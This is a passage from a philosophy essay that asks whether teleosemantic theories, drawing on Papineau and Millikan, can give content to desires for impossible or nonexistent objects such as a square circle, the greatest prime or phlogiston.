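Some beliefs are useful even when false, but this does not explain how a belief could be about an impossible object. Papineau discusses the suggestion that natural selection has disposed people to believe, before an unavoidable fight, that they will not be hurt. The belief stops them flinching even when it is false. He replies that this is a special purpose, and that a belief's truth condition depends on the normal purpose of beliefs, which is to help satisfy desires. In his example, Cuthbert Coward would rather be unscratched than win, so if the belief persuades him to fight, he gets what he most wants only if it is true. People do sometimes come through fights unhurt, so a belief of this type can serve its normal purpose. A belief in a square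 circle might have a special purpose, such as comforting someone who likes paradoxes, but it has never served the normal one.

Papineau's formula for truth conditions also becomes too easy to meet. For any belief, he looks for a true statement of the form "actions based on this belief will satisfy desires if and only if p", and takes p as the truth condition. He notices that this gives strange results for beliefs that are always true. Snow is white and grass is green, so the belief that snow is white will serve its purpose if and only if grass is green. Beliefs that are never true raise the same problem. Leo's belief will serve its purpose if and only if there are unicorns, and also if and only if there is a greatest prime, because the belief won't serve its purpose and neither thing exists.

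### One empty set

An obvious improvement is to require the two sides to agree in every possible situation, not only the actual one. This rules out the unicorn case, because there could have been unicorns and Leo's belief would still have been false. It doesn't rule out the greatest prime case, for a reason that is easiest to see on the view that a content is a set of possible worlds.

A possible world is a complete way that things could have been. If we consider only whether today is sunny and whether it is hot, there are four worlds: sunny and hot, sunny and cold, dull and hot, dull and cold. The content of the belief that today is sunny is the set of the two sunny worlds, and the content of the belief that it is hot is the set of the two hot ones. A belief is true if the actual world belongs to its set, so on a sunny, cold day the first belief is true and the second is false. The content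 of a desire is likewise the set of worlds in which the person gets what they want.

This works well for Ann. The worlds in which she gets a unicorn don't include ours, but there are many of them, and they aren't the same as the worlds in which she gets a dragon. Her desire has a content of its own although nothing satisfies it. For Leo and the schoolchild, the sets are

{w : Leo gets a square circle in w} = ∅ = {w : the child finds the greatest prime in w}.

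Two sets with the same members are the same set, so there is only one empty set, and Leo and the child want the same thing. Necessary truths also have the same content as one another. It is true in every world that there is no greatest prime and that two and two make four, so a child who has learned to add already believes that there is no greatest prime.

The empty set also undermines the explanation of what people do. Papineau suggests, as a first approximation, that an agent will do something just in case the set of worlds the agent wants is contained in the set given by the agent's beliefs about what that action brings about. He uses this rule to make a different point, and would rather do without sets of worlds altogether. But the empty set is contained in every set, so if it is the set of worlds Leo wants, the rule implies that he should be ready to do anything about whose results he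 has beliefs, such as drawing, digging up the garden or going to bed.

Avoiding talk of sets doesn't avoid the problem. On what Shaw calls the standard view, a desire that p is satisfied if p is true and frustrated otherwise. Neither Leo's desire nor the child's can be satisfied, so the two have the same satisfaction conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, teleosemantic theories generally aim to explain the kind of content that goes with truth conditions and satisfaction conditions. If that is all they explain, even a fully successful theory can't distinguish two impossible desires.

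Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation II*, describes the general difficulty as one of grain. Perhaps every creature with a heart also has kidneys, and vice versa, but an animal could have one without the other, so a theory can separate the two concepts by asking what would happen in other circumstances. No circumstances separate equilateral triangles from equiangular ones, yet a beginner in geometry may believe that a triangle is one and doubt that it is the other. Ryder reports that the usual response is that such concepts denote the same thing but play different roles in the person's thinking.

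Some teleosemantic theorists would refuse to meet the demand. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin have objected that explanations by natural selection hold however we describe the things selected, and so can't determine under what description a mind represents something. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, reply that Millikan's theory doesn't have to determine this. She has her own way of solving the classic puzzles about cases such as the morning star and the evening star, which are both Venus, without ascribing different modes of presentation, or ways of representing one object.

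Whatever the merits of this reply for Venus, it doesn't carry over to Leo and the child. Thoughts about the morning star and thoughts about the evening star have a planet in common, so they still have a content if we disregard the description. If we disregard the description of a square circle, nothing is left for the thought to be about. Nor is it enough to say that the two desires play different parts in thinking. They do, since Leo sharpens his pencil while the child looks for factors, but we would still need to know why one of these roles makes a desire about a figure and the other makes it about a number. A theory that accounts for both desires therefore has to be hyperintensional. It must distinguish contents that no possible situation distinguishes. (Some philosophers do this by adding impossible worlds to the possible ones.)

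The frog's case is different because its brain state has too many candidate contents. These are distinct sets of possible worlds, since an air-gun pellet is small and dark but isn't a fly. Even if all the small dark things around the frog were flies, as Fodor supposed, a single stray pellet would be an exception. No object could be a square circle without being the greatest prime, or the greatest prime without being a square circle, because nothing could be either. If we had a principle that settled what the frog represents, we would be using it to choose among conditions that really held, and no such conditions held for Leo's belief.

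### Does every state need its own history?

The five steps assume that a desire can be for something only if earlier desires for that same thing succeeded. Defenders usually reply that teleosemantic theorists need not assume this. Papineau's definition already lets selection favour the ability to form a desire, and an ability can have a long record of success even though some of its products are new. Millikan's derived functions work the same way. The mechanisms that colour an octopus's skin have the function of hiding it. If the octopus settles on a sea bed unlike any its ancestors met, its new skin pattern has the function of hiding it there, although no earlier octopus had that pattern.

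Papineau already needs something like this for certain beliefs, such as a person's belief that all his actions are doomed to failure. If that belief is true, no action based on it can succeed, so its truth condition can't be what makes such actions succeed. Papineau answers that the belief's concepts get their significance from other beliefs, which do guide successful action, and that we can build the truth condition from those concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he could say the same about desires, including the desire to change the past, but adds that he would have to spell this out in detail to be fully convincing.

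On this view, Leo's desire needs no successful ancestors as long as his concepts of a square and a circle have them. But the desire's content still needs explaining. The octopus's new pattern is for matching one particular sea bed because that sea bed is there for its skin to match, whereas Leo has no square circle in front of him for his desire to be about.

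## Building the content from simpler concepts

Leo has no square circle in front of him, but he does have the concepts of a square and a circle, so a defender of teleosemantics can try to build the content of his desire from them. The desire would get its function from these concepts and from the mechanism that joined them. This works only if a new item can have a function that no earlier item performed.

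### A chameleon on a new colour

Millikan's main example is a chameleon, whose colour changes we can assume serve to hide it, though they may also be social signals. The function of the pigment system in its skin is to produce whatever colour matches the surface under the animal, rather than a particular colour such as green or brown. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, sets out Millikan's terms for such cases. The function of matching is relational, because it concerns a relation between the skin and something else. If the chameleon sits on a chair painted a shade of turquoise that no chameleon has ever met, the pigment system acquires the function of turning the skin turquoise. Millikan calls this an adapted function and the chair its adaptor. Like the octopus's new pattern, the turquoise skin has the derived function of hiding the animal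 from predators.

On the definition that Roloff takes from Millikan, an item has an effect as a derived function if three conditions hold:

- the mechanism that made the item has the function of making it and also the function of producing the effect;
- making the item is a step towards producing the effect;
- the mechanism made the item in roughly the way that earlier mechanisms of its type did when they succeeded.

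The second condition excludes functions that merely operate in parallel. Blood carries oxygen and hormones, but neither function is a step towards the other. The third condition includes the word "roughly" so that badly made items can have functions. A false belief, for example, is still a belief, although the mechanism that formed it did not work quite as it does when it forms true ones.

The honey bee's dance fits the same pattern. In *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, Millikan (1990) describes the rule that a bee should tilt its dance ten degrees from the vertical if there is good nectar ten degrees off the line from the hive to the sun. Suppose a bee finds clover to the south-east, in a spot where no bee has found nectar before. The system that produces dances has the relational function of sending other bees to wherever the dancer found nectar. This dance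 therefore has the derived function of sending them south-east, even if a cow eats the clover before they arrive.

Learning can also create functions that are new to the individual. A rat that falls ill within a few hours of eating something will afterwards refuse anything that tastes the same. If it has eaten soap, Millikan argues, avoiding the taste of soap becomes one of its biological purposes, even if no other rat ever fell ill after eating soap. This follows from the general rule and the fact that the rat fell ill after eating soap, so it holds even if soap is harmless and the rat had an infection. A derived function can therefore be useless for the mechanism's own purpose, which here is to keep rats away from poison.

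Justin Garson has objected that Millikan first denies functions to things without ancestors of their own and then gives them "functions of a lesser rank". If he is right, content that rests on a derived function looks second-rate too. Roloff replies that adapted and derived functions are only redescriptions. Saying that the pigment system has the function of producing turquoise just means that it has the function of matching and that the chameleon is on a turquoise chair. Anyone who accepts that a mechanism can have the function of producing a match has already accepted everything else. The reply seems right. If so, any derived function of Leo's desire must follow from a function that some mechanism in him already has, together with his present circumstances.

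### From two concepts to a square circle

The chair, the clover and the soap all exist, and each determines what the new function is. No square circle exists to do this for Leo. But an adaptor does not have to be what the resulting state is about, so Leo's adaptors can be his two concepts, which do exist.

1. Beliefs and desires that contain the concept of a square have led people to cut tiles and fit windows. When these efforts succeeded, they did so partly because the tile or window was square. The concept therefore has the function of guiding people to square things.
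2. In the same way, the concept of a circle has the function of guiding people to circular things, such as wheels and lids.
3. People who could join two concepts were able to look for dry wood or flat stones. The compound helped them because it led them to things that fell under both concepts. The joining mechanism therefore has a relational function, which is to take any two concepts and make a compound that guides its owner to things that fall under both.
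4. Leo's mechanism takes the concepts of a square and a circle. It now has the adapted function of making a compound that guides him to things that are both square and circular.
5. Leo forms a desire that contains this compound. The desire has the derived function of getting him something both square and circular.

| Mechanism | Function it has from its history | What it works on now | What its new product is for |
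|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon's pigment system | Matching the skin to the surface | A turquoise chair | Hiding the chameleon on turquoise |
| Bee's dance system | Sending bees to where the dancer found nectar | Clover to the south-east | Sending bees south-east |
| Rat's learning system | Avoiding tastes that came before illness | The taste of soap | Avoiding soap |
| Leo's joining mechanism | Guiding him to things that fall under both concepts | His concepts of a square and a circle | Getting him something both square and circular |

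This answers the argument from missing history by rejecting its first step, which does not hold for derived functions.

No desire can ever perform the function that Leo's desire has, so one may doubt whether it is a function at all. Millikan notes that things with derived functions are "not always capable of performing" them, because the mechanism that makes them sometimes works in unsuitable conditions. But she is describing badly made items, and Leo's desire is as well made as any desire could be. A closer comparison is an imaginary chameleon that can only be one colour all over and sits across the border between a red tile and a green one. If its pigment system has the function of matching whatever is underneath, no skin of that kind could perform that function there. It would still be odd to say that the system has no function while the animal sits there.

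One could say that the chameleon's system has two conflicting functions, matching red and matching green, but we can't describe Leo's desire this way. He could satisfy separate desires for a square and a circle by drawing two figures. The joining mechanism's function is to lead him to a single thing that falls under both concepts.

### How the result does on the tests

The desire has a content, and a plain square doesn't satisfy it. A square with rounded corners is a harder case. According to Bar-On's *Ruth Millikan/Beyond Concepts*, notes on Millikan's 2017 book that Millikan lightly edited, a word such as "circular" is anchored to an ideal case and describes whatever is close enough to it for the purpose at hand. In a workshop, a single piece of wood might be close enough to both an ideal circle and an ideal square for Leo to have what he wants. The defender needs a stricter concept, and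 geometry can supply one. Calculations about circles go wrong if the figure is only roughly circular, so a concept whose successes came from geometry had to meet a stricter standard than one whose successes came from fitting lids.

The account allows for error. The belief that here is a square circle is true only if the thing is both a square and a circle, so it is always false, and a person who applies the concept to a rounded square is mistaken. Steps 3 to 5 mention concepts and what falls under them, but this does not breach the ban on presupposing content, because steps 1 and 2 have already explained those contents by functions. Burnston (2009), in *Teleosemantics, Externalism, and the Content of Theoretical Concepts*, allows an explanation of content to refer to other contents, provided that these already have an explanation in non-mental terms.

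The concept of the greatest prime is built from other simpler concepts. The greatest thing of a kind is one that no other thing of that kind exceeds, and people have often found such things, for example the tallest tree in a wood or the largest number on a list. The schoolchild learned the concept of a prime by dividing numbers. Together, these concepts give the child's desire the derived function of leading to a prime that no other prime exceeds.

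The two desires now have different contents, although no possible situation satisfies either. The difference comes from their parts. A floor tile can be square but can't be prime, and a history of dealing with tiles and numbers can reflect that. This explains why one desire is about a figure and the other about a number. It also explains Leo's behavior. He draws four corners and sees that the figure isn't round, so he rounds them off and sees that it is no longer square. Each draft meets one part of his desire but not the other, and nothing about the desire would lead him to dig up the garden.

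This way of telling contents apart may be too fine. Wanting a square circle and wanting a circle with four equal sides and four right angles involve different concepts, so they count as different desires, though Leo might well say that he has only one. The defender can accept that there are two, since a theory that merged concepts whenever they necessarily apply to the same things could not describe a beginner who doubts that an equilateral triangle is equiangular. The theory need not also distinguish desires by the order of their concepts, because the joining mechanism has the same function whichever concept comes first.

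### States with parts

All this assumes that Leo's desire has parts that existed before it and can occur in other thoughts. Teleosemantics doesn't generally need this assumption. The frog's brain state and the beaver's slap represent whole situations, and Bar-On notes that such explanations of content involve no sentence-like structure.

A state also needs the right kind of structure. Roloff reports that, for Millikan, representations always belong to systems in which changing one component changes what is represented in a regular way. The angle of a bee's dance, for example, varies with the direction of the nectar. But each run of the dance has only one angle, so a bee can't direct others to a place that is both north and south of the hive. If Leo's mind similarly represented shape with a single setting that could be either "square" or "circle", he couldn't think of a square circle. His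 thoughts have to contain separate items that he can combine even when they conflict, just as he can combine conflicting words in a sentence.

The best-known hypothesis of this kind is Fodor's, that people think in a language-like medium in the brain. One piece of evidence for it is that anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog. The hypothesis is controversial, and if it is false of human thought, this account gives Leo's desire no content. That risk seems tolerable because Leo can say the words "square circle", so he has at least one medium with the right kind of parts, and Millikan's definition gives functions to words as well as to organs. Frogs and bees may lack such a medium, but the account doesn't have to explain how they could want square circles, since nobody thinks they do.

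### Phlogiston and witches

If the concept of a unicorn consists of the concepts of a horse and a horn, and both of these apply to something, then Ann's desire can get its content in the same way as Leo's. But some empty concepts may have parts that are also empty, or no parts, and their content can't be built from concepts that apply to something.

Garson argues that derived functions, which might be expected to help here without any composition, are limited in the same way as composition. A bee can direct others to new places by altering the parts of its dance, but its dance could never represent communism. Roloff replies that the mechanisms that form human concepts are much more flexible. They may have the function of producing a concept of whatever the person has just come across, so that someone who first hears about democracy acquires a concept with the function of collecting information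 about democracies. This is a good answer for democracy, which exists. But nobody has ever come across phlogiston, so in that case the mechanism has no adaptor, and Garson's limit still applies to things that don't exist.

Millikan's view of empty terms comes from her account of how thoughts refer. Millikan (2009), in *How We Make Our Ideas Clear*, holds that a thought is about a certain substance because of the thought's causal history, not because of anything merely in the mind. Her later work replaces concepts with unicepts, each of which is one person's store of information about one thing. A separate mechanism, the unitracker, recognises that thing by whatever means are available. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, wrote about clouds and the sound of a trumpet. Millikan (2025), in *Unicepts*, concludes that people can think of the same thing in quite different ways, and suggests that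 thinking about clouds requires a unicept devoted to collecting information about clouds, but no particular description of them.

A unicept with nothing to track refers to nothing. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Millikan's *Beyond Concepts* gives a child's unicept of Santa Claus as an example. Bar-On reports that Millikan calls these unicepts "vacucepts", and lists two scientific examples beside Santa Claus, Vulcan (a planet that astronomers once thought lay closer to the sun than Mercury) and caloric (a supposed fluid of heat). Millikan compares vacucepts to a young bird that imprints on the moving spot of a laser pointer, so that its tracker has a target that isn't there. Vacucepts can still help explain what people do, because they dispose people to identify things and draw conclusions, even though they do so mistakenly.

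So an astronomer who looked for Vulcan and a chemist who measured caloric did different things, but neither of their concepts referred to anything. If a simple concept's only content is its reference, these concepts have no content, and the account fails the first test as well as the third. Ryder suggests that a theory of content should not imply that people are usually badly wrong about what their own thoughts are about. A few empty names would not violate that condition. But the people who used them were not confused about what they were looking for, which is a reason to try to find parts in these concepts after all.

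The concept of phlogiston is hard to build from simpler ones because it is hard to say which claims about phlogiston belong to the concept and which are only things that chemists believed about it. The concept might be that of the substance that burning things give off, and the concepts of a substance, of burning and of giving off all apply to something. But a burning candle gives off carbon dioxide and water vapour, so on this definition phlogiston exists. A longer definition excludes these gases by adding that phlogiston is in metals and everything that can burn, leaves a metal when heating turns it to powder, and puts out flames once the air has taken up enough of it. Some chemists eventually suggested that phlogiston had negative weight, because metals grew heavier when they were supposed to be losing it. If every claim belonged to the concept, those chemists and their opponents would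 not have been disagreeing about the same thing.

The standard procedure gives the concept a content without using a description, but the content is wrong. A chemist who believed that a candle in a sealed jar was filling the air with phlogiston would correctly predict that the flame would go out, because the candle was in fact using up oxygen. If the condition behind the success fixes the content, the belief meant that oxygen was being used up, and it was true. Some uses of the word did track something real. In the 1770s Joseph Priestley made a gas in which candles burned unusually brightly and called it "dephlogisticated air", and that gas was oxygen. But if a theory implies that the phlogiston chemists were right all along, it can't explain why anyone had to give phlogiston up.

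It therefore matters whether a scientific concept contains a description. Burnston argues that Millikan's theory leaves the content of concepts such as those of the electron and helium indeterminate between a descriptive and a non-descriptive reading. He thinks the theory can settle the matter only by giving up the aim of explaining content in non-mental terms. The concept of helium applies to something on either reading. But phlogiston doesn't exist, so whether the concept of it has any content depends on which reading is right.

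Composition does better with witches. Suppose that a witch is someone who harms others by magic. The concept of magic seems just as empty, but it too can be built from simpler concepts. To harm someone by magic is, roughly, to cause harm merely by wishing for it or by uttering certain words. Wishing, causing and harm are all familiar. None of the women whom courts condemned as witches could cause harm in this way, so the concept is empty, as it should be. Villagers used the name "witch" to collect information about real neighbours. If the concept referred to whatever it had been used to keep track of, rather than to whatever fits this description, it would refer to those neighbours, and there would have been witches.

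On Millikan's view most names carry no description, and a person can think of a kind of thing without knowing anything in particular about it. If Ann's concept of a unicorn works like that, it is a vacucept, whereas Leo's compound has two parts with good histories. The account would then give content to a desire for an impossible object but none to a desire for a merely nonexistent one. To avoid this, a defender of the account has to allow that some names get their content from descriptions. "Vulcan" surely did, since astronomers introduced the name for a planet that would explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit. "Unicorn" probably does too, for anyone who learned it from a picture of a horse with one horn. This departs from Millikan's theory of names, though not from her theory of functions. It does not give content to the concept of a child who has merely overheard the word "phlogiston",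 unless that concept can borrow its content from people who know more.

### A rule that selection never tried on contradictions

Step 3 gave the joining mechanism the function of leading people to things that fall under both concepts. All its past successes involved concepts that can apply to the same thing, such as wood and dryness, so they also fit a different rule, which is to look for something that falls under both concepts if that is possible, and otherwise for something that falls under the first. The second rule makes Leo's desire a desire for a square. The mechanism's history seems to give no basis for choosing between the two rules.

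This is a version of a puzzle that Saul Kripke drew from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work in 1982. Suppose someone has never added 68 and 57. We think that the correct answer is 125 because of what the person means by "plus". But everything the person has done so far might also fit another operation, which Kripke calls quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57; otherwise 5.

If the person meant quus, the correct answer is 5. What they are inclined to say doesn't determine what they mean, because people are also inclined to make mistakes, and some numbers are too large for anyone to add. The instructions in their head don't determine it either, because those could also be interpreted in more than one way. Kripke's Wittgenstein concludes that there is no fact about what the person means.

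Millikan answers that to mean to follow a rule is to have following it as a purpose. A person can state some purposes to themselves, but any such statement needs interpreting, so the most basic purposes must be ones that nobody states. She takes these to be biological purposes, like the heart's purpose of pumping blood. Her example is again the male hoverfly, which doesn't turn towards a passing female but takes a course that will intercept her. If her image is at an angle of θ degrees on his retina and moves at ω degrees per second, he should turn through

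θ − ω/10 ± 180 degrees.

For an image at 60 degrees that moves at 100 degrees per second, this is a turn of 130 degrees. Suppose no female ever crossed a male's view in one direction at between 500 and 510 degrees per second. Every past success then also fits a "quoverfly" rule, which is the same except that the male is to do nothing at those speeds.

Millikan argues that the male does not have the purpose of following the quoverfly rule, because the males of the past did not catch females by following it. The rule's exception can be left out without weakening the explanation of their success. Similarly, a red, fur-lined coat keeps its owner warm because it is fur-lined, and its color is irrelevant. The argument would still hold if every normal hoverfly had a blind spot at the speeds covered by the exception, since doing nothing at those speeds never helped any male to breed. Millikan admits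 that she is assuming the quoverfly rule really is the more complicated of the two, which requires an objective difference between natural properties and artificial ones constructed by philosophers. She also leaves it to psychologists to find out how arithmetic lessons give people the capacity to mean plus.

The reply fits the joining mechanism up to a point. People found dry wood because the compound led them to things that were both dry and wood, and the clause about impossible cases adds nothing to that explanation. But a female hoverfly could have crossed a male's view at 505 degrees per second, and a male that followed the simple rule would then have caught her. The two hoverfly rules therefore differ in their possible successes, even if they don't differ in their actual ones. The simple joining rule could never have led anybody to a square circle, so the two joining rules don't differ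 even in their possible successes.

Millikan's argument, however, depends on what explained the actual successes. The clause about impossible cases did not help explain them, whether or not the untried cases were possible. So the reply does apply to Leo's desire, given her assumption that the simpler rule is objectively simpler. That assumption seems easy to grant here, because a mechanism that followed the other rule would have to detect impossibility before joining two concepts, and for the greatest prime that took a proof.

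A critic could instead say that the function of the joining mechanism has a limited range. A stomach has the function of digesting food, but it doesn't acquire the function of digesting a stone when its owner swallows one. Perhaps the mechanism likewise has no function when it receives concepts that can't apply to the same thing. But it is hard to say where the limit should be. Past successes required an actual thing that fell under both concepts, not merely a possible one. If we build this requirement into the range, a person who looks for dry wood in a flooded forest, where there is none, has a desire with no function. If we leave it out, we have no reason to include the weaker requirement that such a thing be possible. Selection acts on what happens, so it can't favour a mechanism for how it treats possible things that never occur, any more than for how it treats impossible things.

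The exception might also have arisen because people who give up impossible projects save effort, so selection or learning could have favoured minds that treat contradictory combinations differently. Millikan's theory includes something similar. According to Bar-On, Millikan thinks that people test their trackers partly by whether the resulting judgements contradict one another, and that contradictions give the feedback needed to correct or discard a concept. But the different treatment is better understood as the work of a second mechanism, which rejects certain combinations after the first has made them. Somebody who stops looking for a square circle on realising that nothing could be both must already have been looking for something that was both. If the content had been "a square", they would have had no impossible search to give up.

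People have only ever found the greatest thing in a finite collection, so perhaps the rule they learned is to look for something that no other *known* thing of its kind exceeds. The child looking for the greatest prime could then succeed, since there is always a largest known prime, which currently has tens of millions of digits. But past successes do distinguish this rule from the rule of looking for something that no other thing of its kind exceeds. Someone who picks out the tallest child in a room is wrong if a taller one is hiding behind the curtain, even if nobody knows. When such choices worked, they worked because nothing in the collection was greater, not because nobody knew of anything greater.

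These replies all rely on Millikan's assumption that some rules are objectively simpler or more natural than others. A critic who rejects it can still claim that Leo's desire might be for a square. But without the assumption, history would also not determine what people mean by "plus" or even what the hoverfly's turning is for.

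## Desires passed from person to person

Leo may not have thought of the square circle by himself. Suppose he got the desire from Clara, who runs a drawing club and has been looking for a square circle for years, and suppose other members got it from her too. His desire then descends from earlier ones, although none of them ever led anybody to a square circle. If it spread because it somehow benefited the people who had it, it may have acquired a function, whether or not Leo's thoughts have parts. No philosopher seems to have proposed this account of desires for impossible objects, which applies what Millikan and others have claimed about copying in general.

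### How copying creates functions

Millikan's definition of a proper function requires copies, and genes are only one way of making them. Millikan (2021), in *On the Rumored Takeover by the Genes and the Memes*, discusses memes, Richard Dawkins's word for things that spread because people copy them. Her examples include tunes, proverbs, beliefs and values, and desires would fit too. Gil-White (2008) explains that selection can act on ideas. When one person gets an idea from another, the new idea is, in a broad sense, a descendant of the old one. Ideas vary because people copy them imperfectly and think of new ones. People copy popular ideas more, remember them longer and repeat them more often, so those ideas leave more descendants.

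A habit can be common in a group without having spread by copying. Bauer's *Normativity without Artifice* (2007) describes finches on two of the Galápagos islands that drink the blood of live boobies, large seabirds. The finches may have inherited the habit, copied it from other finches, or each discovered it alone by pecking at flies on a booby's white feathers and accidentally drawing blood. Bauer calls a trait "sociogenic" only if members of a group learn it with the help of other members.

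His main example is the food preferences of rats. Rats are wary of new foods, and once they have tried one they are reluctant to eat anything else, yet different colonies eat different things. Pups acquire a taste for foods whose smell reached them through the amniotic fluid or their mother's milk. Adults can acquire a taste from crumbs on another rat's body, even a dead rat's, or from the smell of a food combined with the smell of rat breath. Experimenters trained colonies to eat one of two foods that were equally palatable and easy to get, and the preference lasted long after the trained rats had gone.

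Bauer then asks when such a habit has a genuine function, and offers a test that does not depend on what any rat thinks. Suppose a colony eats almost nothing but thistle seeds, though it sometimes eats the seeds of a similar plant nearby. If those seeds are just as nourishing, eating them does no harm, and Bauer concludes that no standard requires the rats to eat thistle seeds in particular. At most, their foraging is for seeds. If the other seeds are mildly poisonous, the rats that eat them leave fewer offspring, which helps keep the habit stable. Bauer holds that the foraging is then literally for thistle seeds.

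### The circle-squarers

The desire to square the circle with ruler and compass is a good historical example of a copied desire for something impossible. It passed from person to person for more than two thousand years. It was familiar enough in Athens by 414 BC for Aristophanes to joke about it in *The Birds*. In 1775 the members of the Academy of Sciences in Paris resolved to stop examining proposed solutions.

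The search sometimes led to discoveries. In the fifth century BC Hippocrates of Chios, probably with the problem of squaring the circle in mind, found a crescent for which he could construct a square of exactly equal area. Two radii, OA and OB, at right angles in a circle of radius r mark off a quarter of the circle, with area πr²/4. The chord AB has length r√2, so a semicircle drawn outwards on AB has radius r/√2, and its area is also πr²/4. The quarter circle and the semicircle share the sliver between the chord and the arc. Removing the sliver leaves the triangle OAB from the quarter circle and a crescent from the semicircle. The crescent therefore has the same area as the triangle, r²/2, which doesn't involve π.

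Other circle-squarers hoped for benefits that did not exist. The eighteenth-century historian Jean-Étienne Montucla found that many in France believed there was a large reward for success, and that finding longitude depended on squaring the circle.

The copying account works best if people took up the desire to square the circle because those who had it became better geometers. By the selected-effect definition, the desire would then have the function of making people better at geometry. Many circle-squarers did get better at geometry, so the account implies that they got what they wanted and had no reason to be disappointed by Lindemann's proof that the construction is impossible.

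The tradition of trying to square the circle did have successes of another kind, but they don't give the desire the right content either. Archimedes showed that a spiral can be used to find a square equal in area to a circle. If successes like this fixed the content of the desire, his method would have satisfied people who insisted on ruler and compass.

### When the benefit comes from the search

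The philosopher Alexander Pruss describes a case in which a person benefits from pursuing something rather than from getting it. Bob's psychologist tells him that extra adrenaline would do him good, and the most efficient safe way for him to get it is to try to win at tennis. His relentless pursuit of victory releases the adrenaline, and winning adds nothing. The method may even work best if he wants victory for its own sake. Pruss contrasts Bob with Alice, who rides an exercise bike to keep healthy. Such a pattern can also arise without anyone choosing it. Pruss supposes that play serves to make lion cubs strong, although that is not why they play.

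Pruss is discussing purposes in general, not teleosemantics, but copying could produce the same pattern. If the desire to win at tennis spread through a town because trying to win kept people healthy, the players would still want to win. A teleosemantic theorist can offer some account of their desire, because it has often led to winning. Leo's desire has never led to a square circle, so copying could have favoured it only for the benefits of the search.

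The company Leo gets from the club isn't necessarily what he really wants, even if he knows about the benefit. In a post about a bad argument for hedonism, Pruss imagines someone who has a whim for a magic hat only because it produces rabbits. This person doesn't want the rabbits, which are a nuisance.

The account also fails to tell one impossible object from another. Suppose the town has an arithmetic club as well, whose members have picked up from one another a desire to find the greatest prime. Both desires spread because people in clubs enjoy the company. On this account, both are therefore desires for company, as is the desire to find a rare orchid that spreads in a third club. Bauer's test gives the same result, since the clubs are like seeds that nourish rats equally well. At most, the members' desires are to belong to some club.

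A defender can appeal to more specific benefits, though these distinguish only some of the desires. Leo's search for a square circle trains his hand, while a search for the greatest prime trains mental arithmetic, but a search for a round triangle would train the hand just as well. The account can also separate desires that seem the same. If the desire for a square circle spreads in the next town because people there admire hopeless ambitions, the account implies that Leo and someone from that town want different things, even if they use the same words and reject the same drawings.

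An explanation based on how a desire spreads can't even distinguish a desire for an impossible object from a desire with no object at all. Pruss points out that a person may seek to know all about borogroves without realising that the word "borogrove" is nonsense. If Clara had founded a club to look for borogroves, its members could have enjoyed the same company, and their interest could have spread for the same reason.

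The defender could appeal instead to the desire's most immediate effect, as Papineau does when he says that a desire for water has fulfilled its function once water is in the body. Leo's desire makes him search before it brings him any company, so perhaps its function is to produce a search for a square circle. But Leo's search consists of pencil strokes, which count as a search for a square circle because a square circle is what he wants. The proposal therefore presupposes the content it was meant to explain.

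Not everything that spreads does so because it benefits anyone. Paradoxes are easy to remember and fun to repeat, which probably explains why the phrase "square circle" has spread. Few people have ever wanted a square circle, but philosophers have copied the phrase from one another for generations because it is a convenient example of an impossibility. Pierre Jacob regards Millikan's approach as a powerful framework for explaining why people go on reproducing conventional signs. Philosophers go on reproducing this one because it is convenient as an example, but that is not what the phrase means.

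One response is that such functions were never Leo's. Millikan distinguishes the purposes of genes, memes and people, and thinks the relations between them need explaining. González de Prado Salas, in *Whose purposes?*, argues that the purposes evolutionary accounts identify belong to lineages rather than to individual traits or organisms. If he is right, the function of bringing people together belongs to the whole chain of copies that began with Clara. That would explain why the function doesn't match what Leo wants, but it would leave his desire without content.

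### Can the group set the standard?

The defender can use Bauer's test to give the group a larger role. Suppose that when a member of Clara's club stops looking for a square circle and starts drawing ellipses, the others treat him coldly until he either returns to the search or leaves. The search then stays stable because departures from it do badly, as they did in the case of the poisonous seeds. By this test, members of Clara's club ought to look for a square circle, while members of the arithmetic club ought to look for something else.

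A poisonous seed, however, harms a rat whether or not other rats notice, while the club's members turn cold only if they notice and mind that somebody has stopped looking for a square circle. To notice this, they need thoughts about a square circle, which are the kind of thought the account was supposed to explain. If they merely react to ellipses on a member's paper, they are enforcing a standard about what members draw, and a club that wanted round triangles could enforce the same standard.

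Koons and Pruss, in *Must Functionalists Be Aristotelians?*, give this difficulty a general form. They consider the view, inspired by Wittgenstein, that a thing is supposed to do something if it has a role in a game whose rules require this of whatever has that role. They suggest, following David Lewis's work on convention, that a game has a rule when the players believe that others will follow it and intend to follow it themselves if others do. If all mental states got their standards from games, these beliefs and intentions, being mental states, would need a game of their own, and so on without end, or the explanation would be circular. Koons and Pruss find the same fault in the idea that all standards come from the intentions of makers and users. Every mind would then be an artefact of earlier minds, which would themselves be artefacts, and no standard would ever acquire content. They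 also observe that sharks are solitary and play no games, yet surely have mental states.

A defender of copying can accept all of this. Koons and Pruss allow that some standards come from communities, and deny only that these could be the foundation of mental life. A shark's hunger can get its function through its genes. Copying also doesn't require rules. A rat can pick up a food preference from a dead rat, which has no intentions about what other rats eat, and Bauer warns against equating a standard that has a social origin with a social norm. People may often copy one another with similarly little thought. In *Some Thoughts on Millikan's Varieties of Meaning*, DeLancey reports Millikan's claim that people predict one another mostly from patterns in behaviour, including conformity, and finds it plausible that a mechanism encouraging conformity helps to transmit memes.

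This reply avoids the regress for copying in general, but it does little to explain Leo's case. Conformity alone could spread the habit of drawing figures and rubbing them out, but it is hard to see how it could spread a desire for one impossible figure rather than another.

Koons and Pruss also object to the idea of copying itself. Complex organisms never produce exact duplicates, and everything resembles everything else in some respect, so a theory needs a way to determine which resemblances count as reproduction. They argue that real reproduction copies a thing's essential features, and that in living things these are almost entirely functions. If so, we have to know what the functions are before we can identify the copies, so copying can't explain function. A similar worry arises about desires. Clara works in chalk and hums, while Leo works in ink and swears. If his desire counts as a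 copy of hers only because both are for a square circle, the account again relies on content.

The defender can answer that copying is a matter of cause and effect. One thing copies a feature of another if it has that feature because the other did, and would have been different if the other had been different. Leo rejects round figures for having no corners because Clara does, and if she had accepted them, so would he. This seems right for habits and words, since we can trace both without saying what they mean. But then Leo copied only a set of habits and a phrase, and the account still has to explain how these amount to a desire for a square circle.

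### The first person to want it

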